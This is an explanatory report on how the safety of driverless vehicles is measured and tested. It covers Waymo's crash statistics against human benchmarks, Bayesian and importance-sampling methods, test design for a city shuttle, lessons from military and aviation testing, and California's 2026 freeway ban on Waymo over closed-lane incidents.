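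Deaths have fallen about as much as serious injuries only if the ratio of deaths to serious injuries is roughly the same for machine drivers as for human ones, and it may not be. Speeding, drunkenness and unfastened seat belts make human crashes deadlier, and Waymo's cars are designed to avoid all of these. But a machine can also make a survivable crash worse, as a Cruise car did when it dragged a pedestrian who was already underneath it.

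### Injuries, and the drivers who set the benchmark

Injury crashes are common enough to compare directly. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's researchers examined 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types. The journal Traffic Injury Prevention peer-reviewed the study. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* lists its main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes than human drivers.

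Waymo has since applied the same method to all 271.3 million miles. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. With so many crashes, chance alone would shift the 82% by only about three points either way.

The choice of benchmark is a much larger source of uncertainty. Waymo would look only 13% better against RAND's national figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles (0.77 per million). The comparison is poor, because the national figure covers every kind of road, leaves out unreported injuries and counts injured people instead of vehicles in injury crashes.

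Waymo's researchers build their human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of street that Waymo uses, and exclude freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them to compare. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two human-driven cars counts twice, as it would if each car belonged to a company reporting its own crashes. They then divide each city into small areas and weight the human crash rate in each by how much Waymo drives there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

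The final step corrects for unreported crashes. The federal regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded number (1/0.68). Without this correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage to about 74%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made an independent comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers started with the crash reports that companies must send to the federal regulator. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, then judged that an ordinary person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars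 had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for people, according to Smart Cities Dive. That is 68% fewer crashes per mile. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

The two analyses agree less well city by city. The first three columns of figures in the table are from Waymo and cover injury crashes. The last is from IIHS and covers all crashes that a person would report.

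| City | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction, Waymo | Reduction, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% increase, small sample |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | Not covered |

Waymo's crash rate is similar everywhere, while the human benchmark in San Francisco is more than three times the one in Phoenix. San Francisco has the largest reduction in Waymo's analysis but a small one in IIHS's. The two analyses cover different kinds of crash and different years, so both can be right, but the San Francisco benchmark deserves more scrutiny than the others. The overall conclusion doesn't depend on that benchmark, because Waymo's overall rate would still be about 66% lower if human drivers everywhere were as safe as the benchmark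 for Phoenix, the lowest of the five.

### Objections and replies

Critics have asked whether Waymo's cars face easier driving than the humans they are compared with. Analysts quoted by Quartz note that the cars travel only on city roads mapped in advance. Weighting by district corrects for some of this difference, but Waymo concedes that it cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. This matters because crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo's cities also get little snow. The result is still valid evidence about city streets in mild climates, but it provides almost none about motorways in heavy snow.

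Others object to using the average driver as the benchmark. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a robotaxi could beat it while being worse than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for judging how its service changes safety on today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober people drive. A related objection is that Waymo's cars are newer, but their age explains little of the difference. When the reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent models.

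Professional drivers might be the fairest comparison for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attempted this comparison in San Francisco, using crash and mileage data for Uber drivers, but by then Waymo had reported only about a million miles from its driverless pilot there. Waymo says public data on ride-hail drivers are still too limited for comparisons by crash type, an objection that remains largely unanswered.

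The correction for under-reporting can also be criticized, since it is a national estimate and reporting habits vary from place to place. Crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle provide a check on the result, because Waymo doesn't apply the correction to them, and its cars had 82% fewer of those too. Airbag inflation is also less ambiguous than injury, which may depend on whether someone mentions a sore neck.

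Nearly all the data come from the company under examination. Federal law requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, so IIHS had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. It notes that Waymo's competitors release little or no mileage data. An 82% advantage would disappear only if Waymo had driven less than a fifth of the miles it reports, and an exaggeration that large would be hard to hide from the cities, insurers and regulators it deals with. Missing crashes are a more realistic worry. After its car dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco, Cruise submitted a crash report that left out the dragging.

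*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, for every company that reports to the federal regulator. If robotaxis have cut crashes at intersections more than crashes in general, intersections should account for a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The paper finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's results. The comparison cannot show how often robotaxis crash, so a fleet could have a reassuring mix and still crash far too often.

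Waymo counts every crash that involved contact with its car, regardless of fault, unless the car was parked in a valid space. It says that fault is for the law to decide. This makes its record look worse than its driving in at least one respect, rear-end crashes. According to Smart Cities Dive, IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of all injury crashes in Waymo's own data.

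Counting only crashes that were the robotaxi's fault would raise its safety score but hide a danger. A car that brakes for no good reason and is hit from behind may not be legally at fault, even though it helped cause an injury. Counting every crash in which the robotaxi makes contact, regardless of fault, includes these cases. It still misses crashes in which two other vehicles collide while avoiding a robotaxi that stopped in an awkward place. Waymo leaves such crashes out of the comparison because police records of human crashes also leave them out.

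Waymo's safety record doesn't show that a new company's cars are safe if they use different sensors and software. Defenders of driverless cars often cite Waymo's figures as if they described the whole industry, and they do cover most of its rides in the United States, since Bauranov estimates that Waymo provides more than 95% of American robotaxi rides. Between 2021 and 2024, Cruise's cars had 50 crashes that IIHS judged serious enough to report, and Zoox's had 10. Without knowing how many miles each company's cars drove, nobody can tell which company's were safer, or whether either's were safer than human drivers.

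Bauranov also raises an objection that better mileage data would not resolve. An average can fall while machines keep making mistakes that people seldom make. He finds that the same mistakes recur, such as Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year. If none of those incidents injured a child, they added nothing to the injury rate. Federal reporting excludes near misses, so little public information exists about how close such incidents came to causing harm.

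### Starting with some evidence

The 3/r rule assumes that nobody knows anything about the machine before it starts to drive. A developer usually has simulations, track tests and a safety case, which seem wasteful to ignore. Bayesian statistics can include them. An assessor states a prior belief about how probable each possible failure rate is before the driving begins, then updates it as the miles accumulate.

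Few people can honestly state a probability for every possible rate, and an optimistic guess can decide the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues have applied to driverless cars, the assessor has to defend only a limited statement, for example that there is a 90% chance that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The method then uses the complete set of beliefs that fits this statement and is least favourable to the car.

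With no deaths so far, the least favourable case is easy to find. The 90% goes on a rate of exactly a tenth of the human one, the worst that the statement allows. The other 10% goes on a rate just above the human one, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to tell from a safe one. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence, ε the low rate and p the human rate. After n miles without a death, the assessor can be sure that the car is at least as safe as people with a probability of at least

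θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

With θ at 90% and p at 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, this reaches 95% confidence after about 75 million miles, compared with 272 million under the 3/r rule. With θ at 80%, it takes about 157 million. If θ is only 50%, it takes nearly 300 million, so weak prior evidence does not reduce the mileage needed. An assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no miles, so θ needs as much scrutiny as the driving data.

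A good engineering process can justify only a modest prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n of its previous uses. For someone with no other information, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes in ten uses. This assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones, which is rarely certain with software.

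Such a prior helps with cars but not with airliners. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that a system fails at most once in ten billion hours still needs about 830 million hours without a failure to become 95% sure that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

Evidence can also lower confidence. An assessor might start out 90% sure that a fleet is ten times safer than human drivers, and give a 10% chance that it is just as dangerous as they are. If two people die in the first 200 million miles, as in Waymo's record, that confidence falls from 90% to about 40%, using the national death rate as the benchmark for human drivers. A fleet ten times safer would have only about a 2% chance of exactly two deaths over that distance.

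### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the machine stays the same while the miles accumulate. Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software and more than one generation of hardware. The company defends combining them by arguing that splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part to compare, that most of the miles are recent, and that researchers commonly group several makers' products when they study a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Combining the miles is reasonable for estimating how the service has affected safety so far. But when a regulator is deciding whether to approve next month's version, the old miles are evidence only to the extent that the new version resembles the old ones.

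Most updates probably make the car safer, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that this isn't enough for a safety-critical system, because a repair can introduce a new fault and there is no limit to how much harm that fault might do. They see no way to gain confidence that a repair hasn't introduced a fault except to run the changed software for a long time without a failure.

Conservative Bayesian inference can roughly estimate how much driving it takes to restore confidence after a software update. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a fleet's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The company then installs software that, in the assessor's judgement, has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that makes this untrue. The assessor's confidence drops to about 90%. In the least favourable case, the fleet must then drive around 73 million miles without a death before the assessor can again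 be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as human drivers. At Waymo's recent pace, that would take more than four months, and the company may well have changed the software again by then.

Problems can be detected much sooner from injuries than from deaths. At that pace, Waymo's fleet has between two and three injury crashes a week. If an update to every car doubled that rate, the increase would probably be distinguishable from ordinary variation within about a month. An update that doubled the rate of deaths but left injuries unchanged could go unnoticed for years.

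## How is a realistic performance test designed?

A regulator that relies on injuries to expose a bad update finds the fault only after people are hurt. A test before release can find some faults sooner, but only if it resembles the real job, because results often don't carry over when inputs, users or surroundings change.

Suppose a city wants to run ten driverless shuttles between a railway station and a hospital, with one supervisor in a control room. Its transport department has to decide what the shuttles must show before they carry passengers without a driver.

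### From a route to a set of scenarios

The department starts by describing the operational design domain in measurable terms, such as "more than 5 millimetres of rain an hour" instead of "bad weather", which is too vague to test. The description covers the streets, speeds, hours and weather, as well as anything the shuttles depend on, such as a mobile signal. It also covers the people and vehicles they will meet, which on this route include patients on crutches and ambulances.

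Even a measurable condition, such as rain, can be hard to reproduce. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers who spray a vehicle's sensors with artificial rain, or simulate it, should check that the rain resembles real rain and affects the vehicle's perception in the same way, rather than rely on the stated intensity alone.

Next, the department works out which behavioural competencies the route requires. Liu and colleagues, who published a new version of the Mcity method in October 2026, start from a general library of driving skills and keep those that the operational design domain calls for. A shuttle with no roundabout on its route doesn't have to show that it can join one. Each skill is generally tested in one scenario, described by a few numbers that the tester can vary. For a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, these are the pedestrian's speed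 and starting distance from the vehicle.

A library based on human driving will miss some dangers, so the department should add failures specific to machines. For example, the shuttle might lose its connection to the control room, or a person might be trapped underneath it, as in the Cruise crash.

### Choosing the cases

A scenario should get more runs if it is common or if a failure would do serious harm. A patient stepping into the road outside the hospital meets both conditions. A fallen tree is rare, and a shuttle that stops for it harms nobody, so a few runs are enough.

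A test made up only of freak events would miss most autonomous vehicle crashes. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of these crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Most driving is ordinary, so this doesn't mean that ordinary conditions are riskier per mile. Researchers at Virginia Tech choose a relatively small number of cases from a large database of human driving to represent both everyday traffic and rare dangerous events.

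Within each scenario, Liu and colleagues leave out trivial and impossible cases and sample the rest more densely as difficulty rises. They reason that a car that passes an easy case will probably pass similar ones, while passing a hard case is weaker evidence that it will pass others like it. They keep adding cases until passing them all would show with 95% confidence that a car has the skill.

That figure depends on the strong assumption that a car that passes one case would also pass every case in the surrounding neighbourhood. This can be false for software. Autoware got stuck on the small roundabout only when another car was in one particular position, so a tester who tried only the positions on either side could easily have passed it.

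The choice of cases can also change whether a system passes. Autoware passed six of 14 skills in both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the study, but not the same six. In 2025, it turned left across traffic in 53 cases without a collision. In 2026, Liu and colleagues ran 91 left-turn cases three times each, and Autoware crashed in 7 of the 273 runs. It also passed at joining a roundabout in 2025 but failed in 2026, although there were 40 cases both times. Changes in the software or the set-up may explain some of this, but a regulator should want to know whether a system that passed would pass again on a new sample of cases.

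The department can publish the skills it tests and the range of each variable while keeping the exact cases secret. Developers would know that a pedestrian may step out between 10 and 40 metres ahead, but not that the test will use 17 metres. Secrecy also makes it harder to tune the software to the test, as Volkswagen did. A developer whose shuttle fails needs to know why, so the examiner should release the failed case and replace it with a new one. Replacing cases this way requires a large pool of them. Mcity has roughly 50 tests and hundreds of driving scenarios, according to its directors' article in The Hill.

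### Fixing the pass mark in advance

Suppose the department will accept a shuttle that comes dangerously close to a pedestrian in fewer than 1% of hard cases, and wants to be 95% confident that the shuttle meets this limit. The department can choose among several rules.

| Near misses allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a shuttle with a true rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
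| 2 | 628 | 87% |

Under all three rules, a shuttle that is only just unacceptable passes about 5% of the time. But the rule that allows no near misses would fail almost half of the shuttles that are five times better than required. Longer tests fail fewer good machines, so a developer may be willing to pay for the extra runs.

The department has to choose the rule before it sees any results. Otherwise, a developer whose shuttle has a near miss on run 250 can propose extending the test, or argue that the incident wasn't a near miss. Unlimited retakes also weaken the test, because a shuttle with a true rate of 1% has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even if nobody improves it.

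A performance test should not rely on collisions alone to decide whether a system passes. In the 2026 version of their study, Liu and colleagues also measured how close Autoware came to other road users and how long it waited. It hit nobody in 150 runs with a pedestrian at a crosswalk, so it passed. In 140 of those runs, it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had cleared its path, which would annoy the drivers behind. In six others, it entered the space less than a second after the pedestrian had left it.

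### Testing the people as well

A shuttle service depends on its staff and passengers, so a test that leaves them out can pass a service that doesn't work. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) point out that the "system" will often be a team of people and machines. Their military licensing proposal from the Institute for Defense Analyses, *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, would license the team for particular missions in particular conditions.

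In the shuttle example, suppose each vehicle needs the supervisor's help for three minutes every two hours. Ten shuttles then occupy the supervisor for an average of only 15 minutes an hour. But if a power cut puts out the traffic lights and all ten need help at once, the last one waits 27 minutes. Waymo had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals and a surge of requests to its remote staff left some cars stopped in the road. A test with one shuttle and a fresh, attentive supervisor can't reveal these delays.

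The department should therefore test the full fleet with ordinary staff, including some at the end of a shift, and with passengers who haven't rehearsed. Some passengers should use wheelchairs, and some should do inconvenient things such as holding the door open.

Testers sometimes have good reasons to examine one part of a system alone, but the result then applies only to that part. In the Mcity simulation, Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true position of every road user instead of having it interpret camera images. Its failures therefore came from its decision-making, and it could do worse if it also had to detect road users from images.

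### Simulation, track and road

Simulators, test tracks and public roads each make up for weaknesses in the others. A simulator can run a dangerous scenario thousands of times overnight and repeat it exactly after a repair, but everything in it is a model. A test track has real sensors, brakes and wet tarmac, and a dummy can take the place of a child, but each run is slow to set up and the tester has to think of the scenario. On public roads, people do things that no tester would think of, but a failure there can kill someone, and the rarest hazards may not turn up for years.

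The United Nations' proposal for a global regulation, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), requires makers to test in simulation, on a track and on the road. The results are most useful when engineers use those from one setting to design tests in another. If a safety driver has to brake for a cyclist on the road, engineers can recreate the encounter in simulation, vary the cyclist's speed to find where the software fails, and then run the worst cases on the track with a dummy.

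### Checking the simulator against reality

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can be wrong. If it is easier than reality, it hides failures that would happen on the road, which creates false confidence. If it is harder or just different, it creates false alarms, and engineers waste time on faults that the real vehicle doesn't have.

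Testers can find out which errors a simulator makes by running the same software through the same scenarios in simulation and on a track, with the same pass mark. Suppose the department does this for 200 cases.

| | Passed on the track | Failed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in the simulator | 170 | 6 |
| Failed in the simulator | 14 | 10 |

The simulator agrees with the track in 90% of cases, but it missed 6 of the 16 real failures, or 38%, and those are the errors that could kill someone. With only 16 failures, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 65%. The department should run more paired simulator and track tests close to the boundary between passing and failing, where small errors matter most. For a shuttle moving at 10 metres per second, a braking-time error of a tenth of a second shifts the stopping point by a metre.

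Paired runs are evidence of the simulator's accuracy only in the conditions they covered. If every track run took place on a dry day, the department should not count passes in simulated rain.

Research on simulators has focused more on making them realistic than on checking whether simulated tests correctly pass or fail a vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, 179 of which tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. They sorted the measurements into four families: sensor signals, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used more than one family. More realistic images may not change how the vehicle behaves, so the reviewers call for shared collections of paired simulated and real runs that report both false passes and false failures. Outsiders can currently check little of this work because 188 of the studies released no code,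 data or tools.

A simulator can also match reality because someone adjusted it until it did. The simulated drivers at Mcity crash almost exactly as often as Michigan's real ones, partly because Liu and colleagues tuned the simulated drivers' errors so that each type of crash occurred about as often as in real records. Comparing the simulator with data not used in the tuning, for instance from another town, would be a stronger check.

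Official guidance addresses some of these problems. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual and physical tests and justifying any claim that goes beyond the conditions compared. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers the credibility of simulators and confirmatory tests of the vehicle. But *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reviews five approaches to judging simulators and finds that they depend largely on what suppliers report about their own models. The approaches also assess one model at a time, and good models of a camera and a tyre can still form a bad simulator if, for example, the image reaches the driving software too late.

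### Making rare hazards common

Once testers have some trust in a simulator, they can use it to measure failures that are too rare to wait for. Suppose a hazard, such as a child running out from behind a parked ambulance, arises in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and the shuttle fails in 2% of the encounters with that hazard. It then fails twice per million encounters on average, so a tester who samples ordinary traffic needs about 10 million encounters to see 20 failures.

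The tester can instead program the simulator so that the hazard arises in 1 of 10 encounters. In 10,000 encounters there will be about 1,000 hazards and, again, about 20 failures. The hazard is now 1,000 times too common, so each failure counts as only 0.001 of a failure. The estimated rate is

(20 × 0.001) / 10,000 = 0.000002

or two per million, the same as before, from a thousandth of the encounters. In general, the weight of an encounter is its probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. The estimate is about as precise as the one from 10 million ordinary encounters, because both rest on 20 failures. In either case, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.1 per million.

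Tests that simulate real traffic are harder to speed up because a crash may depend on what several drivers do over many seconds. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to decide when a simulated driver should do something dangerous and what the driver should do. The network learns nothing about crashes from uneventful moments, which make up nearly all driving, so the team removed them (99.3% of the data in one experiment) and trained the network on the rest.

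The first tests used a simulated car on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic and about once in 310 in the accelerated traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 accelerated tests, compared with 190 million ordinary ones.

Feng and colleagues then drove a real car running Autoware around two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car perceived. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that reaching it with ordinary traffic would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track.

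Several of the same researchers used a similar approach in the 2026 Mcity work, where simulated drivers cause crashes by making human errors, such as failing to notice a neighbouring vehicle. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two related methods to a commercial self-driving truck system and found failures where plain random simulation found none. Finding failures is enough for an engineer who wants to fix them, but a regulator who wants to know how often they will happen also needs the weights.

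The accuracy of the weights depends on the tester's knowledge of traffic. If children run out near the hospital in 1 of 1,000 encounters instead of the assumed 1 of 10,000, the estimate of two failures per million is ten times too low.

A hazard that nobody has imagined is worse, because it never appears in the test. The method gives an unbiased estimate only if every situation that could lead to a crash has some chance of appearing. Suppose that stretcher trolleys roll into the road in 1 of 100,000 encounters and that the shuttle fails to stop for half of them. That adds five failures per million encounters to the two from other causes, so the true rate is seven, but a simulator without trolleys will give an estimate of two however long it runs. Feng and colleagues describe six layers of a driving scenario and say that they mainly covered two, the shape of the road and the moving vehicles.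 They left other layers for later work, including weather and temporary changes such as roadworks.

### Widening use in stages

Because some hazards will be missing from every test, the department should expose the public to the shuttles gradually and decide in advance what would make it stop the rollout.

| Stage | What happens | Pause if |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | A person drives while the software records what it would have done | The software plans a manoeuvre that would probably have hit someone |
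| Supervised use | The software drives with a safety driver on board | The safety driver has to prevent a tenth dangerous situation before 5,000 km |
| Limited release | Two shuttles run without drivers in daylight | A shuttle injures someone, or the supervisor takes more than a minute to answer |
| Full service | All ten shuttles run at all permitted hours | Injuries or near misses exceed a limit set from the earlier stages |

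Silent running is safe because the software controls nothing, but this also limits what it can show. If the software would have braked earlier than the human driver, nobody learns how the car behind would have reacted. Supervised use does show how other drivers react, though a good safety driver may step in so early that nobody can tell whether the shuttle would have handled the situation safely. Engineers can replay these moments in simulation to estimate what would have happened.

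The number in a stopping rule should come from a calculation. Suppose that one dangerous situation per 1,000 km is acceptable at the supervised stage, which is an average of five in 5,000 km, and that the rule requires a pause at ten. Over that distance, a shuttle that just meets the standard has about a 3% chance of being paused needlessly, while one that is three times as dangerous has about a 93% chance of being paused. Engineers still lack agreed methods for this. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites a call for a firmer statistical basis for stopping rules and estimates of remaining risk in scenario testing.

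It helps to widen one condition at a time. Tate and colleagues imagine a reconnaissance drone that struggles in high winds and near tall obstacles. Its first licence covers light winds over flat ground. It then earns separate licences for stronger winds and for obstructed ground, but may not fly in both conditions at once until it has passed a further stage. If the drone starts to fail after one of these steps, its testers can start by checking what that step changed.

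### How armed forces test weapons

Armed forces have long tested equipment with the people who will use it. In the United States, an operational test is a field trial under realistic combat conditions with typical military users. The law largely bars the contractor's staff from taking part, because they know the equipment too well and want it to pass. Since 1983 a separate Pentagon office has overseen these tests and reported to Congress. In 1985 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, after trials showed it was too little better than older weapons. The programme had already cost about $1.8 billion.

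Military testers also have soldiers play the enemy. These soldiers can hide, jam radios, set out decoys and change tactics according to what works. A fixed list of scenarios can't adapt in this way. Adaptation matters a great deal in testing autonomous weapons, because an enemy who finds one way to fool the software can use it against every copy. Civilian systems have adversaries too. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

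The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the weapon must be tested again. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

These requirements do not settle how much testing is enough. Tate and colleagues concluded in 2016 that traditional developmental and operational testing would generally be insufficient for autonomous systems, because these systems can meet too many situations and some change as they learn. They suggest that testing may never end for systems that learn. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods proven on civilian vehicles still need testing in adversarial conditions and with real operators. It proposes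 starting adversarial testing by 2027 and completing trials under realistic operating conditions by 2030. The researchers' institute, fortiss, hopes to partner in that work.

Independent testing is also vulnerable to politics. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its staff by about half. A city that wants independent examiners will likewise have to protect their budget from people impatient for results.

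### How aviation tests collision avoidance

Airliners carry equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is a new generation of this equipment, developed for the Federal Aviation Administration. Engineers assigned penalties to outcomes such as a near collision or an unnecessary alarm, and a computer worked out in advance which advice had the lowest expected penalty in each situation, so engineers did not write the advice rule by rule.

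Nobody can judge such a system by waiting for airliners to collide. Researchers used radar recordings of real traffic to build a statistical model of how aircraft meet, and they simulate large numbers of encounters with and without the system. They count a near collision whenever two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The main result is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = near collisions with the system / near collisions without it

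Suppose that 1,000 simulated encounters would end in a near collision without the system. With it, 150 still do, and its advice causes another 20 in encounters that would have been harmless. The risk ratio is 170/1,000, or 0.17. Analysts should also report the 20 separately, because the people on those aircraft would have been safer without the system.

The international standard for this kind of equipment limits the ratio to 0.18 if the other aircraft has no such equipment, 0.32 if it has the equipment but its crew does not respond, and 0.04 if it has the equipment and its crew responds. The simulations assume a reaction time for the pilots, so they test the equipment and crew together.

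Crews can also do the opposite of what the equipment tells them, which is worse than not responding. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, an older version of the equipment told one crew to descend and the other to climb. The second crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard. A risk ratio accounts for such behaviour only if the simulation includes it.

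Collision avoidance suits this method because an encounter involves few aircraft, lasts under a minute and has an easily measured result. Radar also provides many records of ordinary air traffic. The shuttle's encounters are more varied, and there is no comparable radar record of how people behave outside the hospital.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

Aviation regulators can require equipment from different makers to coordinate. Developers of cars and robots usually work separately and keep their designs secret, so a regulator is likely to test each product against the same reference vehicles or manoeuvres. The UN rule for automated lane keeping already uses a similar test, with a set of scripted cut-ins. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi et al., 2026) proves that products can all pass such a test and still be unsafe together.

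A line of braking cars illustrates how a realistic performance test is designed. In this example, the cars all travel at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and each starts braking half a second after the car in front.

| Car | Braking rate | Distance covered while braking | Distance including the half-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference car | 6 m/s² | 33 m | 43 m |
| Car A | 8 m/s² | 25 m | 35 m |
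| Car B | 5 m/s² | 40 m | 50 m |

When the reference car follows car A, it has 45 metres to stop, made up of the 20-metre gap and the 25 metres A covers while braking. It needs 43, so it stops in time. When car B follows the reference car, it has 53 metres and needs 50, so it also stops in time. Both pairs are also safe in the opposite order, so both new cars pass the test. But when B follows A, it has 45 metres and needs 50, so it hits A at about 7 metres per second.

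Li and colleagues work out which cars a regulator could approve without knowing what other cars will come to market. In this example, a car must brake no harder than the reference car and stop in no greater distance. Car A fails because it brakes harder than the reference car, and a car that stops unusually quickly is a hazard to whatever follows it. The model holds the gap between cars fixed, but a real car with weak brakes could keep further back, and a regulator might prefer to require that.

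When a regulator adds reference cars, fewer cars can pass alongside all of them, but more of those that pass are certain to be safe with one another. If the regulator made car A a second reference, car B would fail, and other cars could then safely brake as hard as A. This would, in effect, set a convention that cars may brake hard and the cars behind them must be able to cope. Li and colleagues leave open how to choose references for systems as complicated as real traffic.

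They also simulated warehouse robots that differed only in which nearby squares they checked before giving way. Of 256 designs, 38 worked well with copies of themselves, but no more than five of those 38 could safely share a floor. Robots that gave way to the left collided with robots that gave way to the right. A test that recorded only collisions and late deliveries could not show which robots would mix safely. To approve any of them, a regulator would have to record more detail, such as each robot's full path, or choose reference robots that commit every robot to the same way of giving way.

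## Must a machine with a good record obey every rule?

Strangers can share a road because traffic law lets each of them predict roughly what the others will do. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept driving into lanes closed for roadworks. Waymo replied that these incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Its cars also had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles, so the DMV had to decide how far a good record excuses repeatedly breaking a rule.

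### The closed lanes

According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal regulator, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April, and five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo concluded that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

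Waymo stopped freeway rides again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them above other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, but the fix did not prevent further closed-lane incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

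Two incidents prompted the DMV to act. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo came up behind highway patrol cars running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. The Waymo tried to pass them on the shoulder. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down.

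The DMV found that driverless freeway operation posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering zones where workers and equipment were present. Its spokesman stressed in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May. Waymo may still carry passengers on other streets. To return to freeways, it must provide evidence that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operational design domain, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The conditions made public so far include no pass mark or date, which leaves the department to decide how much evidence is enough after seeing the results.

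Waymo also paused freeway rides in other states, and on 19 November it filed two more recalls covering its fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month, the only remedy for the one about closed lanes was still to keep driverless cars off freeways. The other concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but then something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

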